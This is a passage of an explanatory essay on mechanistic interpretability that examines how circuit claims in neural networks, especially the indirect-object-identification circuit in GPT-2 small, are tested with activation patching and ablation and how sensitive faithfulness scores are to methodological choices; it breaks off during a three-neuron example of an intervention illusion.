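# Testing circuit claims in neural networks: robustness checks, failure cases and rival explanations

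## What does a circuit claim say, and what would make it false?

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to explain how the internal parts of a trained neural network compute its outputs. Much of this research involves finding circuits. A circuit is a small part of a network that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as continuing a repeated phrase or choosing which of two names should end a sentence. Researchers have reported circuits in vision and language models, and they usually test them by replacing some of the network's internal activity and measuring the change in the output.

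A localisation claim is the claim that the named parts carry out the behaviour and the rest of the network does not. This empirical claim can be false in several ways, and an experiment that rules out one of them often has no bearing on the others.

### The transformer as a graph

Most language models in this literature are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the information at each position separately. After the last layer, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the more likely the model considers it to come next.

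*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how these parts pass information to each other. At each position the model keeps a running vector, called the residual stream. Every head and every MLP layer takes its input from that vector and adds its output back to it. At any depth, the residual stream is therefore the sum of the original token vector and everything earlier parts have added. The heads within one layer run in parallel, so none of them receives another's output as input.

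Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can change one term and leave the rest alone. This makes it natural to draw the model as a graph. Each head and each MLP layer is a component, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that can read its output. GPT-2 small, an OpenAI model from 2019 with 124 million parameters, has 144 heads (12 in each of its 12 layers) and 12 MLP layers. With the token embedding as the starting point and the logits as the end point, its graph has 11,611 edges.

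A circuit is a subgraph of this graph. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) defines it as the input and output nodes together with a chosen subset of the edges that connect them. The remaining edges and their components form the complement. A subgraph becomes a claim only when someone pairs it with a behaviour and a way to measure that behaviour.

### The indirect object task

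The circuit that other researchers have retested most often comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* by Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022). They studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). A model can solve it with a simple rule, by discarding the name that occurs twice and outputting the other.

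Wang and colleagues generated their prompts by filling 15 sentence templates with random common first names, places and objects. They measured the behaviour by the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small had a mean logit difference of 3.56 and ranked the right name above the wrong one 99.3% of the time. At a difference of 3.56, the right name is about 35 times as probable as the wrong one ($e^{3.56} \approx 35$). The right name's probability averaged only 49%, so the model often gives substantial probability to words that aren't names, which the logit difference does not measure.

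### Activation patching

The basic experiment is activation patching. An activation is the vector that a component produces on a given prompt, and patching replaces it with the vector that the same component produced on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a procedure that goes as follows for IOI:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, one that elicits the behaviour, such as the sentence about Mary and John. Save the activations and note the logit difference.
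2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, which matches the clean one except that the decisive information has changed. "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to" has the same grammar but no repeated name, and so no right answer. Save these activations too.
3. Run one of the two prompts again. When the computation reaches the component of interest, overwrite its activation with the one from the other prompt, and let everything downstream recompute.
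4. Compare the logit difference between "Mary" and "John" in the patched run with its value in the two unpatched runs. Repeat for other components.

Step 3 doesn't specify which run to patch, and the two options test different things. Noising puts corrupted values into a clean run. If the behaviour breaks, the patched activation was necessary to maintain it. Denoising puts clean values into a corrupted run. If the behaviour returns, the patched activation was sufficient to restore it.

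Noising and denoising can lead to different conclusions about which components matter. Suppose component C works only if it gets the right input from both A and B. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it, because the other is still corrupted. If C instead needs the right input from only one of them, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it. A researcher who relied on noising A and B one at a time would then wrongly conclude that neither matters.

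Heimersheim and Nanda also use a made-up example to show that denoising a component may be sufficient to restore a behaviour even when that component is only the last step of the circuit. A toy model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words and raises the logit for "Prize". Noising correctly identifies the head, the neuron and both word embeddings. Denoising the neuron alone restores the behaviour completely, because the neuron's clean activation already contains the results of all the upstream computation.

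Patching in either direction detects only what differs between the two prompts. A researcher who patches between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of" will find components that handle the leader's identity, but will miss any component that registers that the answer should be a country, because its activation is the same for both prompts.

The patches described so far change one component at a time, which suits the search for a circuit. To test a finished circuit, researchers intervene on many components at once. They usually ablate everything outside the circuit and check whether the behaviour survives. Ablation means replacing an activation with a value meant to remove its information, such as zero, its average over a set of prompts, or its value on a corrupted prompt. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*,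 set out four experiments, one for each combination of patch direction and set of components patched.

| Prompt | Replacement | Result that favours the circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Corrupted values in the circuit | The behaviour disappears |
| Corrupted | Clean values in the circuit | The behaviour returns |
| Clean | Corrupted values in the complement | The behaviour survives |
| Corrupted | Clean values in the complement | The behaviour stays absent |

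Ablating the complement in a clean run is a stricter test of sufficiency than restoring the circuit in a corrupted run. Restoring clean values inside the circuit can still let the clean signal reach the output along edges outside the circuit. Ablating every edge of the complement blocks those routes.

### The IOI circuit and its 87%

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that affect them directly, then for heads that affect those heads, and so on towards the input. They used path patching, a variant of activation patching in which the replaced activation reaches only a chosen target instead of everything downstream. They ended up with 26 heads, which they sorted into seven classes by what the heads appear to do.

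| Class | Heads | Stated role on the Mary and John prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first one and signal the repetition |
| Previous token | 2 | Copy information about "John" to the token after its first occurrence |
| Induction | 4 | Use that copy to produce the same repetition signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
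| Name mover | 3 | Attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Write against the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying after a knockout of the name movers |

The paper reports the circuit's size as 1.1% of the model, measured in pairs of a head and a token position. The circuit includes 26 of the model's 144 heads, or 18%.

To test the circuit, the team ran GPT-2 small on IOI prompts and replaced every head activation outside the circuit with its average over prompts from the same template with three unrelated names. This removes the names and the fact that one of them repeats, but keeps whatever is constant across the prompts, including grammar and the fact that a name comes next. The circuit's mean logit difference was 3.10, which is 0.46 below the full model's 3.56. The ratio of the two is the 87% that later papers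 quote.

The 87% figure is a ratio of two averages. It is not the share of prompts the circuit gets right or the share of the mechanism that Wang and colleagues have explained, and Miller and colleagues found that it varies a good deal with the details of the ablation. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on the MLP layers in their main experiments, so "everything outside the circuit" meant every other attention head. When they knocked out all MLP layers after the first, in an appendix, the logit difference dropped to −1.1, which means that the model preferred the wrong name. Stated carefully, the result is that these 26 heads nearly suffice without the other attention heads, provided that all the MLP layers keep running.

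### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit, and much of the later literature uses these or similar ones. Here $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit, and $F(\cdot)$ is the mean logit difference on IOI prompts, measured on whatever remains after the ablation. For a set of components $K$, $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ are the circuit and the full model without those components.

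Faithfulness asks whether the circuit performs like the model:

$$|F(M) - F(C)| \text{ is small.}$$

For the IOI circuit this is the gap of 0.46.

A faithful circuit can still leave out half the mechanism. Suppose a model runs two identical circuits, $C_1$ and $C_2$, side by side, and gives the right answer if either of them delivers it. Then $C_1$ alone is perfectly faithful. To catch such cases, completeness demands that circuit and model also stay alike under damage:

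$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C.$$

If $K = C_1$, the circuit has no components left and fails, while the model still has $C_2$ and succeeds. The large gap shows that the circuit omits $C_2$.

Minimality guards against padding. Every component $v$ in the circuit has to make a difference in at least one setting:

$$\text{for each } v \in C \text{ some } K \subseteq C \setminus \{v\} \text{ makes } |F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)| \text{ large.}$$

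The extra set $K$ is there because a component with a twin looks useless until the twin is gone.

The IOI circuit did less well on completeness and minimality than you might expect from its 87%. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, far too many to test, so the team tested a sample. Random subsets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a greedy search, which built up $K$ one head at a time, found subsets with a gap of up to 3.09, nearly the model's entire logit difference. Those subsets mixed heads from several classes, and the team could not tell from them what the circuit lacks. Every head passed the minimality test, but some barely passed. With the other three S-inhibition heads already removed, removing head 8.10 (layer 8, head 10) lowered the logit difference from 1.01 to 0.24. But removing backup head 11.9 lowered it from 0.45 to 0.41, and only after all name movers and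 negative heads had been removed.

### Five claims of rising strength

"GPT-2 small does IOI with this circuit" can mean any of five things.

The weakest reading of a circuit claim is that the circuit is sufficient under a stated test. If we ablate the rest of the model in the stated way, on the stated prompts, the logit difference stays close to the full model's. The claim is false if the logit difference falls far below that. One experiment can settle it, and the IOI circuit's logit difference of 3.10, against 3.56 for the full model, is decent support.

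A stronger claim is that the circuit is necessary, which is false if the model still does the task without it. The sufficiency test cannot show this, because it never runs the model without the circuit. In IOI, the name movers are the heads that produce the answer, yet when Wang and colleagues knocked out all three in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads took over. Shi and colleagues later tested the circuit as a whole. If the circuit alone performed the task, the scores of the model without it should be statistically independent of the full model's scores across prompts. They were not, so something relevant to the task remains outside the circuit. This test is strict, because a circuit could fail it even if it accounts for most of the model's performance on the task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, reports that circuits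 are rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient all at once.

The next claim is that the circuit is complete and minimal, meaning that it includes every component that contributes and no idle ones. A single subset $K$ that fails the completeness test refutes completeness, and the greedy search found several. Evidence that the circuit is necessary would not have revealed them, because a model can break without the circuit and still rely on components outside it. Shi and colleagues found that about 20% of the IOI circuit's edges could be removed with little effect on its faithfulness. This does not contradict the minimality result of Wang and colleagues, who tested heads rather than edges and counted a head as contributing if it mattered in any one setting.

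"Minimal" in their sense also doesn't mean "smallest". Showing that a circuit is the smallest that suffices requires ruling out every smaller one, not just finding one that works. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) reports such a check on GPT-2 small, using its own IOI templates and its own measure of how well a set of heads performs. No single head scored above 0.073 and none of the 10,296 possible pairs scored above 0.466, but at least one set of three reached the paper's threshold of 0.9. This result doesn't conflict with the 26 heads in the original circuit, because the two papers measure performance differently.

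Another claim is that this is the only such circuit. One equally good alternative would make it false, and the original IOI paper already contains a candidate. Wang and colleagues compared their 26-head circuit with a "naïve" circuit of 13 heads, which left out the backup and negative name movers and had fewer induction and duplicate token heads. The naïve circuit was more faithful, with a gap to the full model of 0.1 compared with 0.46 for the 26-head circuit. It was less complete under random and class-wise knockouts, though the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits.

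In practice, several circuits may pass the tests for completeness and minimality, because the definitions set no thresholds for "small" and "large" and researchers can only sample the subsets. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue more generally, in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, that an ablation experiment supports a claim about the effect of that ablation, "not yet a unique localisation". Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied the settings of circuit discovery within published practice and found circuits whose median overlap was 4% of their combined edges.

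The most ambitious claim is that the parts play the stated roles. It differs in kind from the others because a researcher could identify exactly the right heads and still be wrong about what they do. The claim is false if, for example, a name mover head does not copy the name it attends to. Ablating everything outside the circuit would not reveal this, because the heads in the circuit run undisturbed, whatever their roles are.

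Claims about a component's role need their own experiments, and the IOI paper has some good ones. To test whether the name movers copy names, it fed names through each head's weights as if the head attended to them perfectly. The name was among the top five output tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. For the S-inhibition heads, the paper patched in activations from prompts with altered names or positions. It found two separate signals, one for which name repeats and one for where that name first appeared, and the position signal was more than twice as strong.

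The evidence is thinner for other parts of the circuit. The researchers say they lacked time for some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads. One of the three duplicate token heads, 0.10, did not show up in their test on repeated random tokens. Only four of the eight backup name movers closely resemble name movers; the others attend to both names equally, or to the wrong one. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of a whole explanation. It replaces activations with those from other inputs that should be equivalent if the explanation is right, and checks whether the behaviour persists.

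### Rival explanations

When a circuit passes a test, its authors naturally credit the mechanism they had in mind. The same result could have come about in other ways:

- Intervention artefact: the replaced activation changes the output along a route that is inactive in the model's ordinary running, a possibility that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) works out for patches to part of an activation.
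- Generic damage: the intervention harms the model at large and the score moves for that reason, even upwards, since the logit difference can rise when damage merely weakens a confident wrong answer.
- Hidden backup: a component outside the circuit compensates for an ablated one, so that the ablated one looks less important than it is and the backup stays off the list.
- Distributed computation: a great many components each contribute a little, and the circuit is only the part of them that cleared the researcher's threshold.
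- Prompt artefact: the circuit belongs to the chosen templates and corruptions, and the model handles other instances of the same task differently.
- Equally good alternative circuit: a different subgraph passes the same tests just as well, and the researcher happened to find this one first.

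## How much does the score depend on the way components are ablated?

The IOI circuit's 87% score comes from one particular way of running the test. Miller and colleagues identify six choices in any such test and argue that each affects a circuit's score.

| Choice | Options | Wang and colleagues' test of the IOI circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Granularity | Layers, heads and MLPs, single neurons, learned features | Attention heads |
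| Component type | Nodes, edges or whole paths | Nodes |
| Replacement value | Zero, noise, a mean, a value from another prompt | Mean |
| Token positions | All positions alike, or the ones the circuit names | The ones the circuit names |
| Direction | Destroy the clean signal or restore it | Destroy |
| Set | The circuit or its complement | Complement |

The type of component ablated determines which parts of the network receive the replacement value. Ablating a node replaces its whole output, so everything downstream receives the new value. Ablating an edge changes the input to one receiving component and leaves the original value for the others. A path runs from input to output, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, so testing them all is often impractical. Token position is also a choice, because some circuits specify where in the text each head acts.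 The IOI name movers, for instance, act at the last word of the prompt.

Miller and colleagues tabulated the methods of seven earlier studies and found no two alike. For example, Conmy and colleagues' ACDC algorithm searches for circuits by removing one edge at a time. They replaced the values on edges, at all positions, with values from corrupted prompts. A score of 87% from their method would not measure the same thing as the 87% that Wang and colleagues reported.

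The number of components restored at once can by itself affect how localised a behaviour looks. Meng et al. (2022) restored several neighbouring layers together and concluded that GPT-2 XL recalls facts, such as the city of the Eiffel Tower, mainly in its early-to-middle MLP layers. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) compared this method with restoring layers one at a time and summing the effects of neighbouring layers. Restoring layers together gave a peak 1.4 to 1.75 times as high as summing did, and the peak in the single-layer results was fairly weak. Several layers may do something together that none does alone, but in that case the finding applies to the group rather than to individual layers.

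### What each replacement removes and what it puts in

Ablating a component removes information and also puts a new value in its place. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) calls the effects of these two changes deletion and spoofing. Deletion is the loss of the information the component carried about the prompt, and only this effect shows how important the component was. Spoofing is the harm done by the new value, which can make the model process the prompt as if it were a different one, or give later layers a combination of signals that never occurred in training.

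Zero ablation removes a component's entire output, including the part that is the same for every prompt. Later layers may rely on that constant part, so removing it can worsen the model's performance for reasons unrelated to the task. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) states the usual objection, that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for an activation.

Mean ablation removes what varies across the averaged prompts and keeps what they share, so its effect depends on which prompts and positions go into the mean. Wang and colleagues averaged over prompts from the same template, which kept the grammar. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) pools all token positions of 96 IOI prompts, so its mean also erases differences between positions. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses means over general training text, so ablation also removes information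 shared by all prompts of a task. This paper reports that mean ablation gives much more complete circuits than activation patching. It also acknowledges that using a mean is a weaker check than sampling replacements from the whole training distribution, as causal scrubbing would require.

Resampling inserts an activation that the component really produced on another prompt. The value is a natural one for the component, but it carries the other prompt's content. Miller and colleagues show the consequence on a circuit in Pythia 2.8B, a model from an open research suite, for recalling which of three sports an athlete plays. Replacing every activation with its mean leaves the model at about 33% accuracy, which is what guessing would give. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport gives 0%, because the replacement supplies a wrong answer. The proposed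 circuit also scores 0% under resampling. (The researchers who proposed it were looking for the place where recall happens and did not claim a full circuit.)

The word "resample" refers to two procedures. Miller and colleagues take the replacement value from a corrupted prompt, which for IOI has three unrelated names and no right answer. Li and Janson take it from any other IOI prompt, which has its own repeated name and right answer, so the value can mislead the model more. They call the first procedure, which matches each prompt with a corrupted version, counterfactual ablation.

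The experimenter can also add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the key words, run the model on the result, and restore clean activations one component or group at a time. The noise degrades the information but may not remove it. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the model can still find the right answer if the noise level is slightly below the one in the original work.

Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise to the key word with swapping it for a similar one. On factual recall in GPT-2 XL, noise gave a clear peak around MLP layer 16, while the swap's peak barely stood out. The noise peak was two to five times as high, depending on how many layers they restored together. On some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, however, the swap gave the sharper result.

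On IOI, the two corruptions identified different sets of heads. Zhang and Nanda traced part of the difference to the name movers, which give the right name 58% of their attention on clean prompts. Replacing the second "John" with "Mary" produces a valid IOI sentence with the opposite answer, and the name movers behave normally with the names exchanged. Adding noise to the second "John" instead splits their attention between the two names, 26% to 21%. Restoring the S-inhibition heads recovers the full logit difference after a swap (1.04, where 1 is the clean run) but only about half of it after noise (0.49). In the noised run, the heads downstream no longer respond normally to a correct signal, so experiments on such unusual activations may not show the model's own mechanism.

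### Optimal ablation

Li and Janson propose to choose the replacement so that it does as little harm as possible. For a component $A$ of a model $M$, let $M_A(x, a)$ be the output on prompt $x$ when $A$'s value is fixed at $a$. The optimal constant is

$$a^* = \arg\min_a \; \mathbb{E}_x\, \mathcal{L}\big(M_A(x, a),\, M(x)\big),$$

where the loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures the distance between the ablated model's output and the full model's. The experimenter starts from the mean and finds $a^*$ approximately by gradient descent, the method used to train networks.

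Replacing a component's output with the constant $a^*$ deletes all the information the component carried about the particular prompt, because the constant is the same for every prompt. Replacing it with zero, the mean or a value from a randomly drawn prompt does the same. None of these can give a lower expected loss than $a^*$, which is the constant with the lowest expected loss. This holds even for the random replacement, because it is chosen without regard to the prompt and its expected loss is therefore an average of the losses for different constants. If zero ablation does more damage than $a^*$ does, the extra damage can't come from deleted information, because both delete all of it.

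On IOI in GPT-2 small, optimal ablation of the median head or MLP layer did 33.0% as much damage as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. By this accounting, nearly nine-tenths of the damage measured under zero ablation for a typical component comes from the zero value itself. The ablation method also changes how components rank. The ranking under optimal ablation has a correlation of 0.907 with the ranking under counterfactual ablation, compared with 0.825 for mean ablation and 0.590 for zero ablation.

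The ablation method also changes how much a small circuit seems to explain. Li and Janson searched for IOI circuits under each form of ablation. At 1,000 edges, the best circuit under optimal ablation had a loss 32% lower than the best under counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than under mean ablation and 88% lower than under resampling. When they traced factual recall in GPT-2 XL with an optimal constant instead of noise, the effects were concentrated in fewer layers. Restoring attention layers 30 to 34 at the last word recovered 42.6% of the lost probability with the constant, whereas no window of five attention layers recovered more than 20.2% with noise. Windows centred on layers 15 to 23 recovered 7.0% with noise but only 1.7% with the constant.

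Li and Janson also compare ablation methods using circuits that researchers had found by hand. Under optimal ablation, the best IOI circuit of the same size has a loss only 29% below the manual circuit's. Under the other methods, an algorithm finds smaller circuits that beat the manual one by 84% or 85%. They take this as a sign that the other methods are flawed, since the manual circuits rest on a careful study of the mechanism. I give this argument little weight because it assumes the manual circuit is right, which is what a faithfulness test is meant to check.

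The mathematical argument is stronger, but it applies specifically to how well the model could have done without the ablated component's information. The experimenter trains the constants on the task itself and, for a whole circuit, trains many of them together with the choice of edges. The constants can't encode which name appears in a prompt, since they never vary with the prompt. But they can put the remaining components in a more favourable state than running the model normally does, so a low loss is partly due to the fitted constants.

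### How far the IOI score moves

Miller and colleagues kept the IOI circuit fixed and varied the ablation method. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the score substantially. Resample ablation gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for nodes ($p = 10^{-5}$), not for edges. Treating all token positions alike, instead of using the positions specified in the circuit, lowered the score. Across these variants, some measurements were above 100% and some were below 0%.

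The score also rose with the number of prompts in the average. Wang and colleagues had used about seven per template. This effect is probably related to the gap between means and resampling. A mean over a single prompt is a resampled value, and a mean over a few still carries traces of the names in those prompts. As the set grows, those traces cancel out and the circuit receives less misleading input.

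The most awkward result for the IOI circuit comes from the variant that best matches the original claim. Wang and colleagues described a set of edges at stated positions. When Miller and colleagues tested exactly that, the median score was well over 100%, so on a typical prompt the circuit favoured the right name by more than the full model does. Something outside the circuit must therefore reduce the full model's preference for that name. Heimersheim and Nanda describe how leaving out such components can make an incomplete circuit look complete, because a circuit with half of the helpful components and none of the harmful ones can appear to recover the model's full performance.

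The choice of ablation method affects other circuits' scores differently. In a small model that completes variable names in Python documentation, the circuit scored low when the test followed its stated token positions, which suggests that much of its computation happens at positions missing from the original description. With edge ablation, that circuit scored much higher when mean values were used than when resampled values were used. No general correction would convert one kind of score into another.

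### Selected edges and everything around them

Search algorithms such as ACDC select individual edges, but most circuit studies then evaluate whole components. In this source-level evaluation, a component with even one selected outgoing edge keeps all its outgoing edges, including those the algorithm rejected. Edge-level evaluation keeps only the selected edges.

Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, measured the difference in five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. In their copying task, the model saw five arbitrary words and a sixth, then ten unrelated words, then the first five again, and had to produce the sixth. They ran ACDC on five sets of prompts, four that differed in word frequency and one mixed, and took the edges selected for all five as a shared core. Source-level evaluation raised the core's accuracy by 22 percentage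 points in the smallest model and by 85 points, from about 12% to about 97%, in the largest.

The 85-point gap is an extreme case and doesn't carry over to an ordinary published circuit. The shared core is incomplete by construction, and in the four larger models the full ACDC circuits already recovered at least 80% of the model's accuracy at edge level, which leaves much less room for inflation. But a set of edges that scores 12% on its own scored 97% in the source-level test, so that test can't detect missing edges. A source-level score is therefore hardly evidence for a claim that particular edges carry out a behaviour.

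For the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored higher when edges were ablated than when nodes were, which looks like the opposite result. The choice of measure may explain the difference. Cutting the extra edges of a retained component removes harmful influences as well as helpful ones, and removing the harmful ones can raise the logit difference above the full model's. Accuracy on the copying task was already close to its ceiling, so it had little room to rise.

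### What to measure and how to average it

The experimenter also has to choose a measure, and some measures can't capture certain effects. For example, the two negative name movers push the right name down. When Zhang and Nanda swapped the second name, the corrupted run gave the original right name an average probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower that probability by 0.03 at most. They counted a head as detected if its effect lay at least two standard deviations from the mean, which on the negative side meant below about −0.027. A harmful head therefore had to push the probability almost to zero. Head 11.10 reached −0.022 and went undetected, but they detected both heads when they used the logit difference instead.

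The choice of measure can also change where an effect appears to be concentrated. On factual recall with swapped words, Zhang and Nanda found that the MLP layers' total effect at the last word of the subject was 4.33 times their effect at its middle words when measured by probability, but 1.22 times when measured by logit difference. Probability depends exponentially on logits, so adding 2 to a logit may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, as Heimersheim and Nanda note. They advise computing several measures and trust the logit difference most when these disagree. The logit difference is unaffected by components that raise all names equally, which makes it suitable for studying a circuit that chooses between two names.

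Even with the logit difference settled, there are two ways to turn it into a percentage. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts, and the circuit has 3 and 1.5. Wang and colleagues' method averages first and divides afterwards:

$$\frac{(3 + 1.5)/2}{(4 + 1)/2} = \frac{2.25}{2.5} = 90\%.$$

Dividing first and averaging afterwards gives

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{3}{4} + \frac{1.5}{1}\right) = \frac{75\% + 150\%}{2} = 112.5\%.$$

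For the same outputs, the circuit scores below the full model by the first method and above it by the second. The first method weights each prompt by the full model's logit difference, so the first prompt counts four times as much as the second ($0.8 \times 75\% + 0.2 \times 150\% = 90\%$). The second method weights prompts equally, but a prompt on which the full model's logit difference is close to zero can dominate the result, because that difference is the denominator. On the IOI circuit, Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by dividing before averaging.

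The circuit's logit difference was off by 1 on the first prompt and by 0.5 on the second, which neither percentage shows. The average absolute error is 0.75, or 30% of the model's average logit difference. Averaging lets an undershoot on one prompt offset an overshoot on another, which is a reason to report the spread across prompts as well.

Some papers also subtract a baseline. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) defines faithfulness as

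$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[m(C) - m(\emptyset)]}{\mathbb{E}[m(M) - m(\emptyset)]},$$

where $m$ is the measure, $C$ the circuit, $M$ the full model and $\emptyset$ the model with everything ablated. If the full model scores 4, the circuit 3 and the fully ablated model 1, faithfulness is 67%, compared with 75% without the baseline. Subtracting it keeps a circuit from getting credit for what the model does with no circuit at all, but it brings the ablation method into the score a second time, since the baseline depends on it too.

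### An edge that belongs to one circuit and not to another

Miller and colleagues do not conclude from this variation that faithfulness scores are unreliable, although the results so far could be read that way. Their best evidence comes from a model whose mechanism is known in advance because it was built with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer. The model, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the fraction of characters so far that are "x". For the string y, x, z, x, w it gives 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 and 2/5.

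One edge in this model runs from the input to an attention head in the second layer. The head uses this edge only to get each character's position in the string. Resampling replaces the edge's value with one from a different string, but the positions are the same in both strings, so the output doesn't change. By this test, the edge isn't part of the circuit. Zero ablation removes the position information and makes the output wrong, so the edge has to be included.

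Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms against the zero-ablation circuit, and the algorithms seemed to miss part of it. All three rely on resampling or an approximation of it. Miller and colleagues adapted two of them to work on edges and scored all three against the resampling circuit, and all three recovered it perfectly. The algorithms had seemed to fail because they were first scored against a circuit based on a different ablation method from their own.

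Whether the edge belongs to the circuit depends on whether tracking position is part of the task. IOI presents the same choice. A replacement that preserves "a name comes next" tests how the model picks between two names, while one that removes it also tests how the model knows to produce a name. Corrupted prompts allow finer distinctions. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that swapping the two names everywhere in the prompt traces which name is the answer but not its position, because the other name becomes the answer and takes the same position. Changing the second "John" to an unrelated name traces whether the model registers a repetition. In Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corrupting the second "John" missed most of the name movers, while corrupting the first mention of both names revealed all three with almost every technique they tried.

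Miller and colleagues conclude that "the task cannot be separated from the ablation methodology". I think this is right about the choice of which information a replacement preserves. But it goes too far as a general defence of the scores, because if every ablation defined its own task, no bad score could count against a circuit. It also doesn't cover the size of the averaging set or the order of averaging, since details such as using seven prompts per template aren't part of anyone's hypothesis about GPT-2.

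I also doubt their suggestion to use zero ablation for the wider IOI question of how the model knows to output a name. Judging by Li and Janson's figures, most of the damage from zero ablation does not come from deleting information. Replacing activations with their mean over ordinary text would also remove the expectation of a name, without relying on an arbitrary value.

### Which changes should a claim survive?

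A reasonable rule is that a circuit's score should hold up under changes to the test that leave the question the same. It should be stable across fresh random draws and larger averaging sets. If it depends on the order of averaging, the author should report both numbers. It should also be roughly the same whether components are replaced with means or with resampled values from the same corrupted prompts, since both remove what varies across those prompts and keep what is constant. Heimersheim and Nanda add that when the aim is to confirm a finished circuit, all reasonable measures should agree.

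Other changes alter the question being tested, so a different result doesn't contradict the first. Corrupting different words, or removing information that all the task's prompts share, can legitimately add components that the first test left out. So can switching direction, or ablating the circuit instead of its complement, because one version tests necessity and the other sufficiency. Testing nodes instead of edges, or different positions, also tests a different claim, but here the circuit's description determines the choice. A circuit described as edges at stated positions needs to be tested on those edges at those positions.

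Some recent circuit claims hold up when the ablation method changes. *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) studies a model that learns from examples in its prompt to add one to every sum. Ablating the heads said to supply the extra one made the model return to ordinary addition every time, whether the replacement was zero, a mean or a value matched to the individual prompt. *Conditional Co-Ablation* tried four replacements when ranking heads in the IOI task. A baseline that ablates one head at a time scored from 0.603 with zeros to 0.753 with means, while the paper describes its own ranking, which looks for backup heads, as stable across all four. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) includes this check as a routine step, measuring the effect of a fixed set of heads under removal and under patching in both directions, without assuming that one circuit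 will rank first in every test.

Other circuits pass only under the ablation rule used to find them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found their circuits using resampling. They added edges that ACDC had selected for only one set of prompts to the shared core. In the largest model, this raised the core's accuracy by 0.76 under resampling, 0.14 under mean ablation and less than 0.01 under zero ablation. *Circuit Condensation* (2026), which trains models so that a behaviour fits into fewer edges, also replaces cut edges with values from a corrupted prompt. Under mean ablation, its circuits for completing Python documentation scored 0.00 in Gemma-3-1B and Llama-3.2-3B, but 0.92 in the smaller Llama-3.2-1B. The paper's comparison of circuit sizes still holds because it is made under a single replacement rule, but the zero scores would contradict a claim that those two circuits can do the task without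 the rest of the network.

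## Does an intervention reveal the model's own mechanism or create a new one?

Patching can put the network in a state it never reaches on its own, so a change in the output may be an artefact of the patch.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, show that when a researcher patches only part of an activation, it is hard to avoid creating activations outside the natural range. Suppose the natural activations for one class of inputs fill a disc of radius $r$. If a patch combines the first coordinate of the disc's rightmost point with the second coordinate of its topmost point, the result lies $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre, outside the disc. With enough patches, some results will fall outside the natural region whatever its shape, unless it is a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

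Grant and colleagues also measured the shift for three common methods: adding the average difference between two classes, replacing activations with the reconstructions of a sparse autoencoder (a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features), and patching a learned subspace. In each case, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than the natural ones were from each other. They point out that this doesn't make the methods' conclusions wrong.

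Patching a whole head or MLP layer with its value from another prompt keeps that component within its natural range, so only its combination with the rest of the run may be unnatural.

### An illusion with three neurons

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda, uses a tiny network to show how a patch can create a new pathway. The network takes a number $x$, sets its three hidden neurons $(h_1, h_2, h_3)$ to $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs $0 \cdot h_1 + 2 \cdot h_2 + 1 \cdot h_3$, which equals $x$.

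- The disconnected neuron, $h_1$, tracks the input but has no effect on the output.
- The dormant neuron, $h_2$, would affect the output but is always 0.
- The working neuron, $h_3$, carries the input to the output.

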